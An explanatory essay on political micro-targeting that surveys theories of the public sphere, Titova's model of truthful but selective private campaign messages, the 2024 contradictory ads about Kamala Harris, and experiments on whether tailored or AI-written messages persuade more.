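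Solon Barocas pointed out in *The Price of Precision* (2012) that targeting can also make an election result hard to interpret. If a candidate wins by promising twenty different things to twenty groups, nobody can say which policy the voters have endorsed. He also feared that people who realise how much campaigns know about them will withdraw from politics. This is how the ordinary Panopticon works, by affecting people who know they are being watched. Tufekci's reversed Panopticon, however, depends on people not thinking about the surveillance, so both effects could occur in the same country, but to different people. Telling voters more about how campaigns use their data might protect them from hidden persuasion but also discourage some of them from taking part.

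### People who cannot compare what they see

The philosopher Silvia Milano and three colleagues later described the problem from the recipients' side in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*. They start from the fact that advertising regulators have relied heavily on complaints, which usually come from people who are not the victims. A financial adviser might report an advertisement for a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report a fashion advertisement that exploits teenagers' worries about their bodies. The adviser and the teacher can do this because they see the same newspapers and posters as the people at risk, and know enough to recognise the trick.

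If the advertiser targets only teenagers, or only people in debt, the teacher and the adviser never see the advertisement, and the people who do see it are those least likely to object. Milano and colleagues call this loss of a shared view "epistemic fragmentation". Their example is a car advertisement with a sexist stereotype that reaches only people who agree with the stereotype. Online, each person's "personal context", which consists of facts about that person and the content they see, is hidden from everyone else.

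This differs from a filter bubble, in which personalisation gives someone too narrow a range of information. A voter who saw advertisements from every party could be well informed and still not know that one party was frightening her elderly neighbour with a false story about pensions, because she couldn't see what her neighbour was seeing. People are even less likely to notice advertisements they aren't shown. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a well-paid job cannot tell that the employer is showing it only to men, unless she compares notes with someone who has seen it.

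Milano and colleagues reason from examples, mainly in commercial advertising, and do not measure how many complaints were never made. Opponents and journalists are paid to look for faults in political advertising, so they may find shared problems sooner if they can get hold of the advertisements. According to an article on the website Stuff, some broadcasters asked their audiences during the 2019 British election to send in the targeted political advertisements they had received, which campaign groups and academics could then examine.

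Banning targeted advertising would not necessarily restore a shared view. As Milano and colleagues note, two people will still see different things if the articles and posts around the advertisements are personalised.

### Habermas on digital media

Habermas (2022) returned to the public sphere sixty years after his first book on it, in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*. He mentions individualised advertising, but these articles and posts concern him more. He worries that platforms let everyone publish without the editors who used to select and check what reached the public. He writes that digital media are making everyone a potential author, as printing made everyone a potential reader, but that it took people a long time to learn to read.

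He suspects that some users withdraw into groups whose members confirm each other's opinions. He calls these spaces semi-public because anyone can join in principle, but members talk with the intimacy of private letters and reject dissenting voices. They may then come to see newspapers and broadcasters as one more rival camp rather than as part of a public sphere that includes everyone. They could still read the news, but its corrections would no longer persuade them.

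Habermas expects citizens to disagree. He writes that "to argue is to contradict", and he wants several public opinions to compete, which requires citizens to pay attention to the same topics. Micro-targeting would therefore damage his ideal if it left citizens not knowing what the others are arguing about, but not merely by leaving them with different views.

Habermas admits that "we lack the data to test this hypothesis", and some of the figures he cites suggest the change was still limited. In a survey of European Union countries in late 2019, 77 per cent of people named television as a main source of national political news and 20 per cent named social media. Print declined much faster: printed newspapers and magazines reached 60 per cent of Germans in 2005 but only 22 per cent in 2020. He also thinks that growing inequality, and governments that ignored part of their electorate for decades,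 may have done deeper damage to public debate.

### Four separate claims

Tufekci, Milano and Habermas blame different people for the decline of public debate, and a reader can accept some of their reasons while rejecting others. Their arguments combine four claims:

- The persuasion claim is that tailored messages move people more than the best single message would.
- The secrecy claim is that messages seen only by their targets escape rebuttal and let a campaign say different things to different people.
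- The exclusion claim is that targeting leaves out people whom campaigns judge unlikely to vote or to be persuaded.
- The division claim is that personalised content leaves citizens without shared topics and facts to discuss.

Any of these could be true while the others were false. Bob Dole's telephone calls in Iowa repeated his television commercials, so they involved no tailoring, but Steve Forbes still could not hear and answer them. If a campaign posted all its tailored advertisements on a public website, they would not be secret, but the tailoring might still work. A party that sends one leaflet to regular voters and nobody else excludes people, even if it also prints the leaflet in the newspaper. A ranked feed could leave two neighbours with nothing in common to discuss, even if nobody was trying to persuade either of them.

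Each claim therefore needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | In a randomised experiment, people who get a message chosen for them change their minds more than people who get the best single message | Both groups change by about the same amount |
| Secrecy | Campaigns say things in targeted messages that they avoid or contradict in public, and opponents do not respond | Campaigns say much the same everywhere, or opponents soon find and answer the targeted messages |
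| Exclusion | Campaigns contact unlikely voters less as their targeting improves, and contact would have led some of them to vote | Targeting brings in people whom earlier campaigns also ignored |
| Division | People with more personalised media share fewer topics and facts, and experiments show that personalisation is the cause | People still meet the same main stories, whatever media they use |

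To test the persuasion claim, researchers need to compare a tailored advertisement with a good general one. Showing that the tailored advertisement works better than no advertisement isn't enough, since the general one might have worked just as well. A bitterly polarised electorate doesn't prove the division claim either, because two people who quarrel over the same tax plan share a topic and may know each other's arguments very well.

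The claims can also strengthen each other. A false message does more harm if it is both persuasive and hidden from anyone who could correct it. But the secrecy claim would still hold if experiments showed that tailoring does not make messages more persuasive, because an untailored lie also does more harm when nobody can answer it. Even if all four claims were false, there would still be objections to the surveillance. A voter may reasonably dislike a campaign guessing her religion or health, even if the guess never changes a vote.

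### Did a single public ever exist?

The claims about secrecy and division assume that people lose something valuable when they no longer share a public sphere. The philosopher Nancy Fraser questioned how valuable the old one had been. In *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), she thought critics of democracy could not do without Habermas's concept. But she argued that he had idealised one public, made up of propertied men, and neglected the others.

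Fraser drew on historians who found that exclusion was part of how this public worked. Joan Landes showed that French republicans promoted a "rational" and "manly" style of speech, in deliberate contrast to the salons, where women had more influence. Geoff Eley described the clubs and societies of England, France and Germany as a training ground for middle-class men preparing to govern. Claiming to ignore rank helped set these men apart from both the aristocracy and the poor. Fraser concluded that people cannot remove differences of status from a discussion just by declaring them irrelevant.

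This weakens Tufekci's claim about the third harm, because targeting cannot have ended debate in which status did not matter if such debate never existed. The ideal can still serve as a standard for judging public debate.

Fraser also rejected the assumption that many competing publics are always worse for democracy than a single one. Workers, peasants and women had formed their own publics almost from the start. Mary Ryan's research described how nineteenth-century American women without the vote took part in public life through charities, moral reform societies, street protests and parades. Fraser called such groups "subaltern (subordinate) counterpublics". Critical Legal Thinking's *Nancy Fraser* (2016) quotes her definition of them as places where members of subordinate groups develop their own account of their "identities, interests, and needs".

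Her main example was the American feminist movement of the late twentieth century, which had its own journals, bookshops, conferences and meeting places. There, women found terms such as "sexual harassment" for experiences that many of them shared but that people had treated as private misfortunes or normal behaviour. They then took these terms into general debate. They might never have done so if they had had to start in a public that men dominated. Political theorists have largely accepted the point. *The Long Life of Nancy Fraser's "Rethinking the Public Sphere"* counts the move from one public to many among the established ideas in work on deliberative democracy.

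If Fraser is right, the claim about division needs to be narrower. Separate discussions are not harmful in themselves, and may help people whom the main discussion ignores. They become harmful when the groups can no longer hear and challenge each other.

### The case for targeting

Defenders of targeting can add that a message for everybody tends to address the majority's concerns, so a voter with an unusual problem may never hear what any party would do about it. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2018) describe possible benefits as well as dangers in *Online Political Microtargeting*. Targeting could match campaigns more closely to what voters care about, interest more of them in politics and increase participation. It may also reach people who don't follow the news on television or in newspapers, and it can be cheap enough for a small party.

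Suppose a new animal welfare party can afford to show an advertisement to 50,000 voters, and 10 per cent of voters care strongly about the subject. If the party picks voters at random, it reaches 5,000 who care, but if it uses a model like the one in the earlier example, where 31 per cent of the voters flagged had the trait, it reaches more than 15,000. National television would probably cost more than the party's whole budget, so only its larger rivals can afford the beneficial inefficiency of broadcasting.

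Larger rivals can also use targeting, however, and they often have better data and more money for experiments. The platform may also charge more to reach people who seem unlikely to respond, as Ali and colleagues found. Cheap outreach therefore helps a small party be heard but may not narrow the gap with larger ones. Showing people only what seems relevant to them can also leave them uninformed. If a campaign shows its housing policy only to tenants, homeowners may not learn of a plan that would affect their property and taxes.

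Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues also warn that a party could mislead voters by presenting itself to each of them as devoted to a different single issue. A large party that appears to be an animal welfare party to some voters and a farmers' party to others is not open about what it stands for, and it depends on neither group learning what the other was told. An animal welfare party that writes only to animal lovers does not mislead them in this way. Most of the benefits of targeting do not depend on this secrecy. For example, a small party could target its advertisement just as cheaply if everyone else could look it up.

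### An audience on a list

Members of a counterpublic take part in it knowingly. They know roughly who else belongs, can answer each other, and can decide together what they want. This counts against a further defence that some might offer, that targeting gives each minority its own public much as feminist journals did. Those journals were also on sale to anyone, so an outsider who disagreed with an article could buy the journal and write a reply. Fraser thought that counterpublics served partly to prepare arguments for a wider audience, and she later wrote in *Transnationalizing the Public Sphere* that publicity should "discredit views that cannot withstand critical scrutiny".

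A campaign assembles its audience from a database. If it writes to 2,600 voters whom a model has flagged as animal lovers, none of them knows who the others are, or even that there are others. They cannot check whether they all got the same promise, or act together to hold the party to it. They may also fail to recognise a problem they share. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* builds on the idea of epistemic fragmentation to argue that profiling can keep people from making sense of their own experiences. The feminists who named sexual harassment did so after talking to each other and discovering that it had happened to many of them.

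The contrast has exceptions. Some groups, such as dissidents under a dictatorship, have had to meet in secret because openness would have destroyed them, but their members were not hidden from each other. A targeted advertisement can also help form a public if it invites its recipients to a meeting, where they can see who else has come and compare what the party told them.

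## Why can private messages win a vote that public ones would lose?

Voters who compare what a party told them might catch it in a lie. Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, shows that they can have good reason to compare even if the party never lies. In her mathematical model, a candidate who says only true things can tell different truths to different voters and so win some elections he would be certain to lose if everyone saw the same advertisements. The model makes the secrecy claim precise and shows which conditions it depends on.

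### Policies on a line

Titova places policies on a line from −1 to 1, with the status quo at 0. Suppose a town is voting on when its bars must close. They now close at midnight, so midnight is 0. Each 0.1 on the line stands for ten minutes, and negative numbers mean earlier closing. A challenger cares only about winning and already knows what closing time he will introduce if he wins. The voters do not know, and at the start they think every time between 22:20 and 01:40 is equally likely.

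Each voter has an ideal policy. In Titova's main example, voters judge other policies by the square of their distance from that ideal, so a policy twice as far away is four times as bad. They vote for the option with the smaller average squared distance, and a tie goes to the challenger. "Left" voters have an ideal of −0.2, or 23:40, and "right" voters have one of 0.4, or 00:40. Left and right are only directions on the line here.

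Private messages can turn the challenger's loss into a win only when neither the left nor the right is a majority alone but the two together are. An example is a town of 100 voters with 40 on the left, 40 on the right, and 20 who like midnight best and always reject him. If either side were a majority, he could win it over openly and would not need targeting. If most voters liked midnight best, nothing he said would help.

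The challenger may make any statement about his policy that includes the truth, so he can leave things out but not lie. If his policy is 0.1, he can announce that or say that it lies between −0.4 and 0.2, but he cannot say that it is below 0. The voters understand how he campaigns and draw sensible conclusions from what he tells them.

### Why one message for everyone fails

For a voter with ideal policy v, the status quo has a squared distance of v². A policy x has a squared distance of (x − v)², which equals x² − 2vx + v². The voter therefore approves of an uncertain policy only if

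2v × (average of x) ≥ average of x².

The right-hand side is positive unless the policy is certain to be 0, so the left-hand side must be positive too. That requires the average policy to be on the voter's side of 0. People who want earlier closing will accept a gamble only if they expect the bars to close before midnight on average, and people who want later closing only if they expect the average to be after midnight.

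If everyone starts with the same belief and sees the same advertisement, everyone expects the same average closing time. That average cannot be both before and after midnight, so at most one group approves and the challenger loses. This holds however vague or precise the advertisement is. Titova (2024), an earlier draft of the paper, proves this for squared distances, while the 2025 version assumes it so that the results also cover other preferences.

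This result is closely related to the median voter theorem. In a majority vote over policies on a single line, no alternative can beat the policy that the middle voter likes best. In this town that policy is midnight, yet the challenger can beat it with private messages.

### Two true messages

The challenger truthfully tells left voters whether his policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and tells right voters whether it lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

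| | Left voters | Right voters |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal policy | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Winning message | between −0.4 and 0.2 | between −0.4 and 0.8 |
| Average squared distance of the challenger's policy, given the message | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Squared distance of the status quo | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| How often they approve | 30% | 60% |

A left voter who gets the winning message thinks that every policy from −0.4 to 0.2 is equally likely. Integration over that range, which is 0.6 wide, gives the average squared distance from her ideal:

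(1/0.6) ∫ (x + 0.2)² dx from −0.4 to 0.2 = (0.4³ + 0.2³) / (3 × 0.6) = 0.072 / 1.8 = 0.04

The status quo is 0.2 from her ideal, and 0.2² is also 0.04, so she is indifferent and votes for the challenger. If the range extended to 0.3, the average would be about 0.063 and she would reject him. The same calculation for a right voter gives 0.576 / 3.6, or 0.16, which again equals the squared distance to the status quo.

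Both groups approve when the policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2. That range covers 0.6 units of a line 2 units long, so the challenger wins 30 per cent of the time. With public advertisements, he would never win. Titova proves that no strategy can raise his chance of winning above 30 per cent. The model also allows for outcomes in which he wins less often, depending on how voters interpret his messages.

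Suppose he plans to close the bars at 00:10. He tells left voters that closing time will be between 23:20 and 00:20, and right voters that it will be between 23:20 and 01:20. Both statements are true, and both groups vote for him. But the left voters have made a mistake, because the new time is 30 minutes from their ideal and the current closing time, midnight, is only 20 minutes from it. If he plans to close at 23:30, the right voters make the mistake instead. Every winning policy except midnight is worse than the status quo for one of the groups whose votes he needed. That group accepts the gamble because the message it received also covers policies it would like.

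A challenger whose policy is 0.5 cannot send left voters the message that would win them over, because it would be false. He could truthfully say that his policy is between −0.4 and 0.5, but left voters would not expect that message, and in Titova's solution they assume the worst when they hear an unexpected one.

### More extreme voters are easier to win

If the right voters' ideal moves from 0.4 to 0.5, they dislike the status quo more and will accept any policy from −0.5 to 1. Left voters prefer a policy of −0.45 to one of 0.19 because it is closer to their ideal. The challenger therefore changes his message to them, extending the range of policies they will accept to −0.5 at one end and shortening it to 0.179 at the other. The new range is 0.679 wide, so he wins about 34 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent if he kept his old message.

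A more divided electorate lets him win with a wider range of policies. The winning policies also move to the left, away from the voters whose views became more extreme, because those voters now want change badly enough to risk a policy further from their own views.

### What the result needs

The advertisements have to stay private. If the two groups in the original example saw each other's messages, both would know that the policy lay between −0.4 and 0.2. Left voters would still be indifferent. But the policy's average squared distance from right voters' preferred position would be 0.28, against 0.16 for the status quo, so they would reject the challenger.

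Publishing all the advertisements therefore removes his advantage, even if nobody learns his exact policy. The voters need the same information, but it need not be common knowledge, since each of them votes on her own view of the policy. They do have to learn what the others were told, so a public record that nobody reads would not help. The advertisements must also be published before the vote. Titova notes that Facebook released 1,433 targeted advertisements by Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, in July 2018, two years after the referendum.

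Private messages also work only if people vote at least partly to express a preference. A right voter who cares only about the result would reason that her vote can matter only if the left voters also approve, which they do only when the policy is between −0.4 and 0.2. She would therefore ignore the attractive part of her message, from 0.2 to 0.8, because the challenger loses in those cases anyway. The rest is worse for her than the status quo, so she would vote against him. Titova shows that the challenger has no chance if all voters reason like this, but has some chance if they put any weight on expressing their own preference. Few people in a large election are likely to reason this way, since one vote almost never decides the result and they would need to know what the other group wants.

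In the model, voters know that the challenger sends different messages to different groups, and they allow for it correctly. Labelling an advertisement as targeted would tell them nothing new, and they still wouldn't see the message sent to the other group.

The strategy also works only if voters can trust each statement to be true. If the challenger could say anything, he would promise left voters an early closing time whatever he was planning, and they would ignore him. Because he cannot lie, voters believe what he tells them, and he can persuade them by leaving things out. A fact-checker who examined each advertisement alone would find no false statements.

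Finally, the challenger must be the only candidate who can target voters. If both candidates can do it equally well, each has a reason to tell voters what the other leaves out, and the voters choose as they would with full information. Titova concludes that the danger comes from one side having better data or technology than the other.

### Models in which targeting informs people

Other economists have reached almost the opposite conclusion about targeting. In *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, Schipper and Woo (2019) find that elections turn out as if voters were fully informed when candidates can micro-target, but not otherwise. In their model, candidates also tell the truth but may be vague.

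Voters can infer more from a candidate's silence when the candidate could have messaged them privately. Suppose a candidate for mayor says nothing in public about bar closing times. A voter who wants later closing cannot tell whether the candidate opposes it or supports it but wants to avoid annoying other people. If the candidate could have told her privately but didn't, she can conclude that the answer would have disappointed her. Candidates then have little to gain by hiding anything. The argument assumes quite sophisticated voters, who notice which subjects a candidate has avoided and ask why.

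The result changes again if messages don't have to be truthful. In *Microtargeting, voters' unawareness, and democracy*, van Gils, Müller and Prüfer (2024) model an interest group that knows a fact relevant to the election and can lie about it without penalty. Moderate voters would change their vote depending on the fact, but radical voters would support the same party either way. Radical voters still benefit from knowing the truth, for example because it helps them decide whether to bother voting.

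When messages are public, a moderate interest group cannot inform moderate voters without also informing radical ones. Economists use the term "discipline" for this effect, in which the presence of one audience keeps the sender honest with another. With private messages, the group can tell each radical voter whatever suits it. Those voters know this and ignore what the group tells them, so they lose a source of information.

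In this model, targeting harms some voters even on its own, but it can change who wins only if voters also do not know the political position of the message's sender. Titova likewise finds that targeting cannot swing these elections when candidates' statements are cheap talk, meaning claims that they can make freely and that voters cannot check. A campaign that wants to win by targeting needs either facts that voters can verify or a way to hide its identity.

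*Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025) shows that a campaign can also gain without misleading anyone or hiding anything. In its model, voters are unsure of their own preferences, and political content prompts them to think. Suppose Lucy leans towards candidate A. She has a 73 per cent chance of voting for A and will otherwise stay at home. An advertisement has an 80 per cent chance of strengthening her view, which would raise her chance of voting to about 80 per cent. It has a 20 per cent chance of making her doubt, which would lower her chance of voting to about 40 per cent. On average, the advertisement lowers her chance of voting for A by about one percentage point.

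Candidate A should therefore leave Lucy alone and advertise to Ryan, who leans just as strongly towards candidate B, because that would hurt B about as much as advertising to Lucy would hurt A. Eldar and Hidir find that targeting the other side's supporters is the best strategy when they use an empirical estimate of how strong a preference people need before they bother to vote. With a different distribution of these thresholds, a campaign does better by mobilising its own side. The effect in the example is tiny, but it does not depend on secrecy, because Ryan would still have doubts if the advertisement were public.

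### Private messages from a hidden sender

In *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness* (van Gils, Müller and Prüfer, 2026), the same researchers tested a simpler version of their theory in a Vienna laboratory. "Unawareness" again means not knowing who sent a message and what the sender wants. The experiment had 432 participants, mostly students, and the main results come from 144 of them.

Participants played in groups of four: one interest group, two majority voters and one minority voter. The computer chose one of two situations at random and showed it only to the interest group. In each situation, one party was better for the majority voters and the other for the minority voter. Voters earned 90 points for choosing the party better for them, 27 for choosing the other, and 60 for abstaining. The interest group shared the majority's interests two-thirds of the time and the minority's otherwise.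 It told the voters, truthfully or not, which situation they were in.

At first, the interest group could send different messages to the two kinds of voter, who did not know whose side it was on. Majority voters earned 67.7 points per round on average and the minority voter earned 61.5, hardly more than the 60 points for abstaining. The researchers then required the interest group to send everyone the same message, or disclosed whose interests it shared, or did both:

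| Change | Effect on majority voters' points | Effect on the minority voter's points |
|---|---|---|
| Same message for everyone | −1.2 | +2.8 |
| Sender's interests disclosed | +9.6 | +5.1 |
| Both | +8.2 | +15.7 |

Both effects of the public-message rule alone could have been due to chance, and so could the minority voter's average gain of 5.1 points from disclosure alone. With both changes together, each kind of voter clearly gained.

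When the interest group shared the majority's interests, the public-message rule alone cut how often the party that was better for the majority won, from 72 per cent of the time to about 52 per cent, mostly because there were more ties. The researchers describe this as a loss of efficiency. But part of the majority's earlier success had come from the interest group misleading the minority voter. The group told that voter the truth only 60 per cent of the time with private messages, compared with about 85 per cent with public ones. Van Gils and colleagues think that, for democratic legitimacy, it matters most whether individuals vote in line with their own interests.

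The experiment supports the idea that secrecy about the sender and secrecy about the message do more harm together than either does alone. It is less useful as a test of Titova's model, because its sender could lie outright and the challenger in her model cannot. It also had only one sender, so no opponent could reply.

### Opposite advertisements about Kamala Harris

In the 2024 US presidential election, an obscure group called Future Coalition PAC showed different voters contradictory messages about Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. It was a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it acts independently of the candidates. Jewish Insider's *New Republican super PAC airing contradictory ads about Harris’ Israel record*, published in September 2024, described the group's digital advertisements in heavily Arab and Muslim areas of Michigan, which presented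 Harris as a firm supporter of Israel. Many voters there were angry about the Biden administration's policy on the war in Gaza. In Pennsylvania, which has a sizable Jewish population, the group accused her of "pandering to Palestine".

404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting* reports that the Michigan advertisements suggested Harris was beholden to the beliefs of her Jewish husband, Doug Emhoff. Those in Pennsylvania called her antisemitic and claimed that she supported denying Israel weapons. On Snapchat, the group targeted ZIP codes with many Muslim or many Jewish voters.

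Targeting by ZIP code is crude because the codes cover whole neighbourhoods, so other residents were bound to see the advertisements too. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist who saw the Michigan version, told Jewish Insider that showing it to him had "missed the mark". The method was closer to posting leaflets through every door in a district than to the individual predictions that worry Tufekci.

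Reporters found the advertisements through records that the platforms published. Jewish Insider used Facebook's ad library to see where the Pennsylvania videos were running, and 404 Media used Snapchat's data on targeting. HuffPost had reported the opposing messages before 404 Media traced the ZIP codes.

Finding out who was paying took longer. When Jewish Insider wrote about Future Coalition PAC, the group had spent nearly $530,000 and had not disclosed its donors. 404 Media later traced the money through other newspapers' reporting. Elon Musk had given tens of millions of dollars to Citizens for Sanity, which passed the money to Building America's Future, a non-profit that was the PAC's only funder. A voter who saw the PAC's name on an advertisement would have learned almost nothing about its interests.

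As in Titova's model, the group told voters with opposing preferences different things about the same candidate. But the group was attacking an opponent, whereas the challenger in her model describes his own plans. Its messages also went beyond the selective but true statements in the model, because Harris did not support the arms embargo that some activists were demanding.

Nobody quoted in these reports had measured whether the advertisements changed any votes. Roe thought they could alienate Muslim voters from Harris, but might backfire if supporters of Israel saw them. Eric Levine, a Republican fundraiser, feared that the Michigan version would give hesitant Jewish voters a reason to vote for Harris. Larry Ceisler, a Democratic operative in Pennsylvania, expected little effect because both groups already knew her position. Donald Trump won both states, but too many other things influenced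 the results to tell whether these advertisements had any effect.

### How common are contradictions?

Adrian Hemond, a political strategist in Michigan, told Jewish Insider that "we all do this", but he was speaking of misleading tactics in general, and a consultant has some interest in making them sound normal. In most of the other examples, campaigns varied their emphasis more than they contradicted themselves. Harris's own campaign ran advertisements aimed at Arab and Muslim voters in Michigan, featuring her criticism of Israel's conduct of the war. Jewish Insider also cites a Washington Free Beacon report that Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, aimed some Facebook advertisements at people interested in the "State of Palestine" and excluded those interested in "Jewish studies".

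Titova mentions an older example. In 1960, John F. Kennedy's campaign distributed two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights to African American churches. Kennedy made sure that the people most likely to welcome his position heard about it, but he did not tell other voters the opposite.

Press reports cannot show how often campaigns contradict themselves, because journalists look for the most striking cases and seldom write about campaigns that say the same thing to everyone. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need all of a campaign's advertisements, a record of who saw each one, and a consistent way of coding the positions the advertisements take.

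A researcher who counted contradictions between advertisements would miss the strategy in Titova's model, even if the count were perfect. "Between 23:20 and 00:20" and "between 23:20 and 01:20" do not contradict each other, and after comparing the two advertisements, the researcher would probably conclude that the challenger had been a little vague. To detect the strategy, the researcher would also have to ask whether each group would still have voted for the challenger after reading the other group's message.

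## Does tailoring a message make it more persuasive?

Future Coalition PAC told opposite stories about Kamala Harris to voters it assumed wanted opposite things from her. Most campaigns want everybody to support the same candidate or policy. For them, tailoring is worthwhile only if different arguments work best on different people. If one argument works best on nearly everybody, a campaign can use it for all of them without collecting data.

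### How to measure the gain

Suppose an electorate consists of two groups of equal size, and a campaign has tested two messages in favour of a new tax. The table shows how many points each message adds to support for the tax.

| | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets message A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone gets message B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| First group gets A, second gets B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

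Either message alone moves the electorate by 4 points on average. Sending each group the message that suits it moves the electorate by 5.5 points, so the gain from targeting is 1.5 points. In general:

gain from targeting = average effect when each person gets the message best for them − average effect of the best single message

Now suppose a copywriter thinks of message C, which moves the first group by 7 points and the second by 6, for an average of 6.5. C is the best message for each group, so targeting gains nothing over sending C to everyone. The first group still responds more strongly than the second. People can differ a good deal in how persuadable they are, but a campaign has no reason to tailor its messages if the same one works best on everyone.

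In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa cites a large study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), which found that US presidential advertisements had small effects that varied little between people or between advertisements.

The formula also assumes that the campaign knows which group each person belongs to. If the campaign guesses correctly for 77 per cent of people, which is the accuracy worked out earlier for predicting a voter's party from Facebook Likes, the average effect in the example falls from 5.5 points to 4.8, and the gain from tailoring falls from 1.5 points to 0.8. If the campaign guessed by tossing a coin, there would be no gain.

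### Matching advertisements to personality

The best-known early evidence came from commercial advertising. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, matched advertisements to people's extraversion or openness to experience. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that over 3.5 million people were involved. Matched advertisements got up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 10,000 viewers would otherwise buy a product, a 50 per cent increase means that 15 do.

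The main criticism of this work is that Facebook did not deliver the advertisements at random, so the matched ones could have reached people who were already more likely to buy. Even a sample of millions does not reduce this bias.

Later researchers avoided the problem by showing people advertisements in surveys. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, took ten political advertisements that had run on Facebook in Britain and used a language model to score how much each text would appeal to people high in openness. They asked 440 people, and later another 804, to rate how persuasive each advertisement was. People gave slightly higher ratings to advertisements that matched their openness. In two further studies, language models rewrote each advertisement once for people high in openness and once for people low in it. With ChatGPT's versions,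 the effect of matching was less than half as strong as with the original advertisements. With versions by GPT-3, an older model, the effect could have been due to chance.

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter when a message reaches many people. They estimate that if 100,000 people saw perfectly matched advertisements instead of typically matched ones, about 2,500 more would rate the message's persuasiveness above the midpoint of the scale. But someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their mind. The researchers cite a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with measured attitudes or intentions, a fairly loose connection. They also compared better-matched advertisements only with worse-matched ones, not with the best single advertisement, so their results cannot be used in the formula.

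Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found across four studies with 1,788 participants that messages ChatGPT had tailored to the recipient's psychological profile were more influential than messages without personalisation. Telling people about the tailoring may not protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested warning popups in three studies and found that personality-matched political advertisements were still more persuasive.

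### Choosing among finished advertisements

The formula requires a comparison with the best single message. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) was designed to make that comparison. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the researchers first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about either an immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021, or a universal basic income. They used the results to find the best advertisement overall and to train a model that predicted which one would work best on a given person. They then randomly assigned more than 5,000 new participants to see the best overall advertisement, the one predicted to work best on them, one picked at random, or none.

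Choosing each person's advertisement by one attribute, such as their party, was up to 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. In the tax example, the gain was 38 per cent (1.5 points on top of 4). Using several attributes did not increase the gain. The gain varied greatly between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign.

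These findings support targeting but offer little evidence that it needs to be fine-grained. A campaign that knows only its voters' party can divide them into two or three groups and get all the gain this study found, though it first has to test its advertisements on thousands of people. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company selling goods online can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting, whereas a campaign has trouble finding out how people voted.

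Jacobs-Harukawa ran a similar test six days before the 2020 US presidential election, with five of the Trump campaign's advertisements against Joe Biden. The first 1,416 participants saw one at random. Jacobs-Harukawa then used a model trained on their answers to select an advertisement for each of the next 845. Targeting made no detectable difference over the whole sample. But among the 586 participants who supported neither party and had not yet voted, the share who disliked Biden was 8.7 percentage points higher with targeting, and the share who intended to vote for him was 7.1 points lower.

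Those are large effects, though the result on voting intention was not statistically significant in one alternative analysis. The experiment compared tailored advertisements with randomly chosen ones, which are easier to beat than the single best advertisement. However, Jacobs-Harukawa calculates that 98 per cent of the effect on unaligned voters came from matching people with advertisements, and almost none from showing the stronger advertisements more often. The choice of advertisements helps to explain this. The five addressed clearly different audiences, such as gun owners and people concerned about veterans, and the experiment deliberately left out any that seemed likely to outperform the rest.

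### Messages written for one reader

A campaign can use a language model to write a new text for each voter instead of choosing among finished advertisements. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested such messages on 8,587 Americans. Participants first answered ten questions about attributes such as their age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words in favour of one of four policy positions. For some participants it used between one and nine of their true attributes, and for others it used false attributes or none. A control group read nothing.

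The table shows how far each kind of message moved people compared with the control group, in percentage points.

| Issue | True attributes | No attributes | False attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All four issues | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

Overall, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the general ones, though the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. They did clearly worse on China and NATO. Messages that used nine attributes were no more persuasive than messages that used one.

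The last column matters for real campaigns because their profiles contain many mistakes, as in the earlier animal welfare example. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person were only half as persuasive as general ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A campaign that tailored its messages could therefore lose more support from wrong guesses than it gained from correct ones.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. One argument for a policy may be the most persuasive for nearly everyone, as message C was. GPT-4 may not accurately predict what groups such as religious women over sixty think about NATO. Or it may predict a group's most common view correctly but write to a stereotype, which would put off the many members who don't fit it. A better model could overcome the second and third problems, but not the first.

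In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on political teaching in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view. The general and tailored messages moved attitudes by about the same amount, and most of the effects in the two experiments were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The model had many personal details for tailoring its messages, including each person's income, religion, marital status, city and party.

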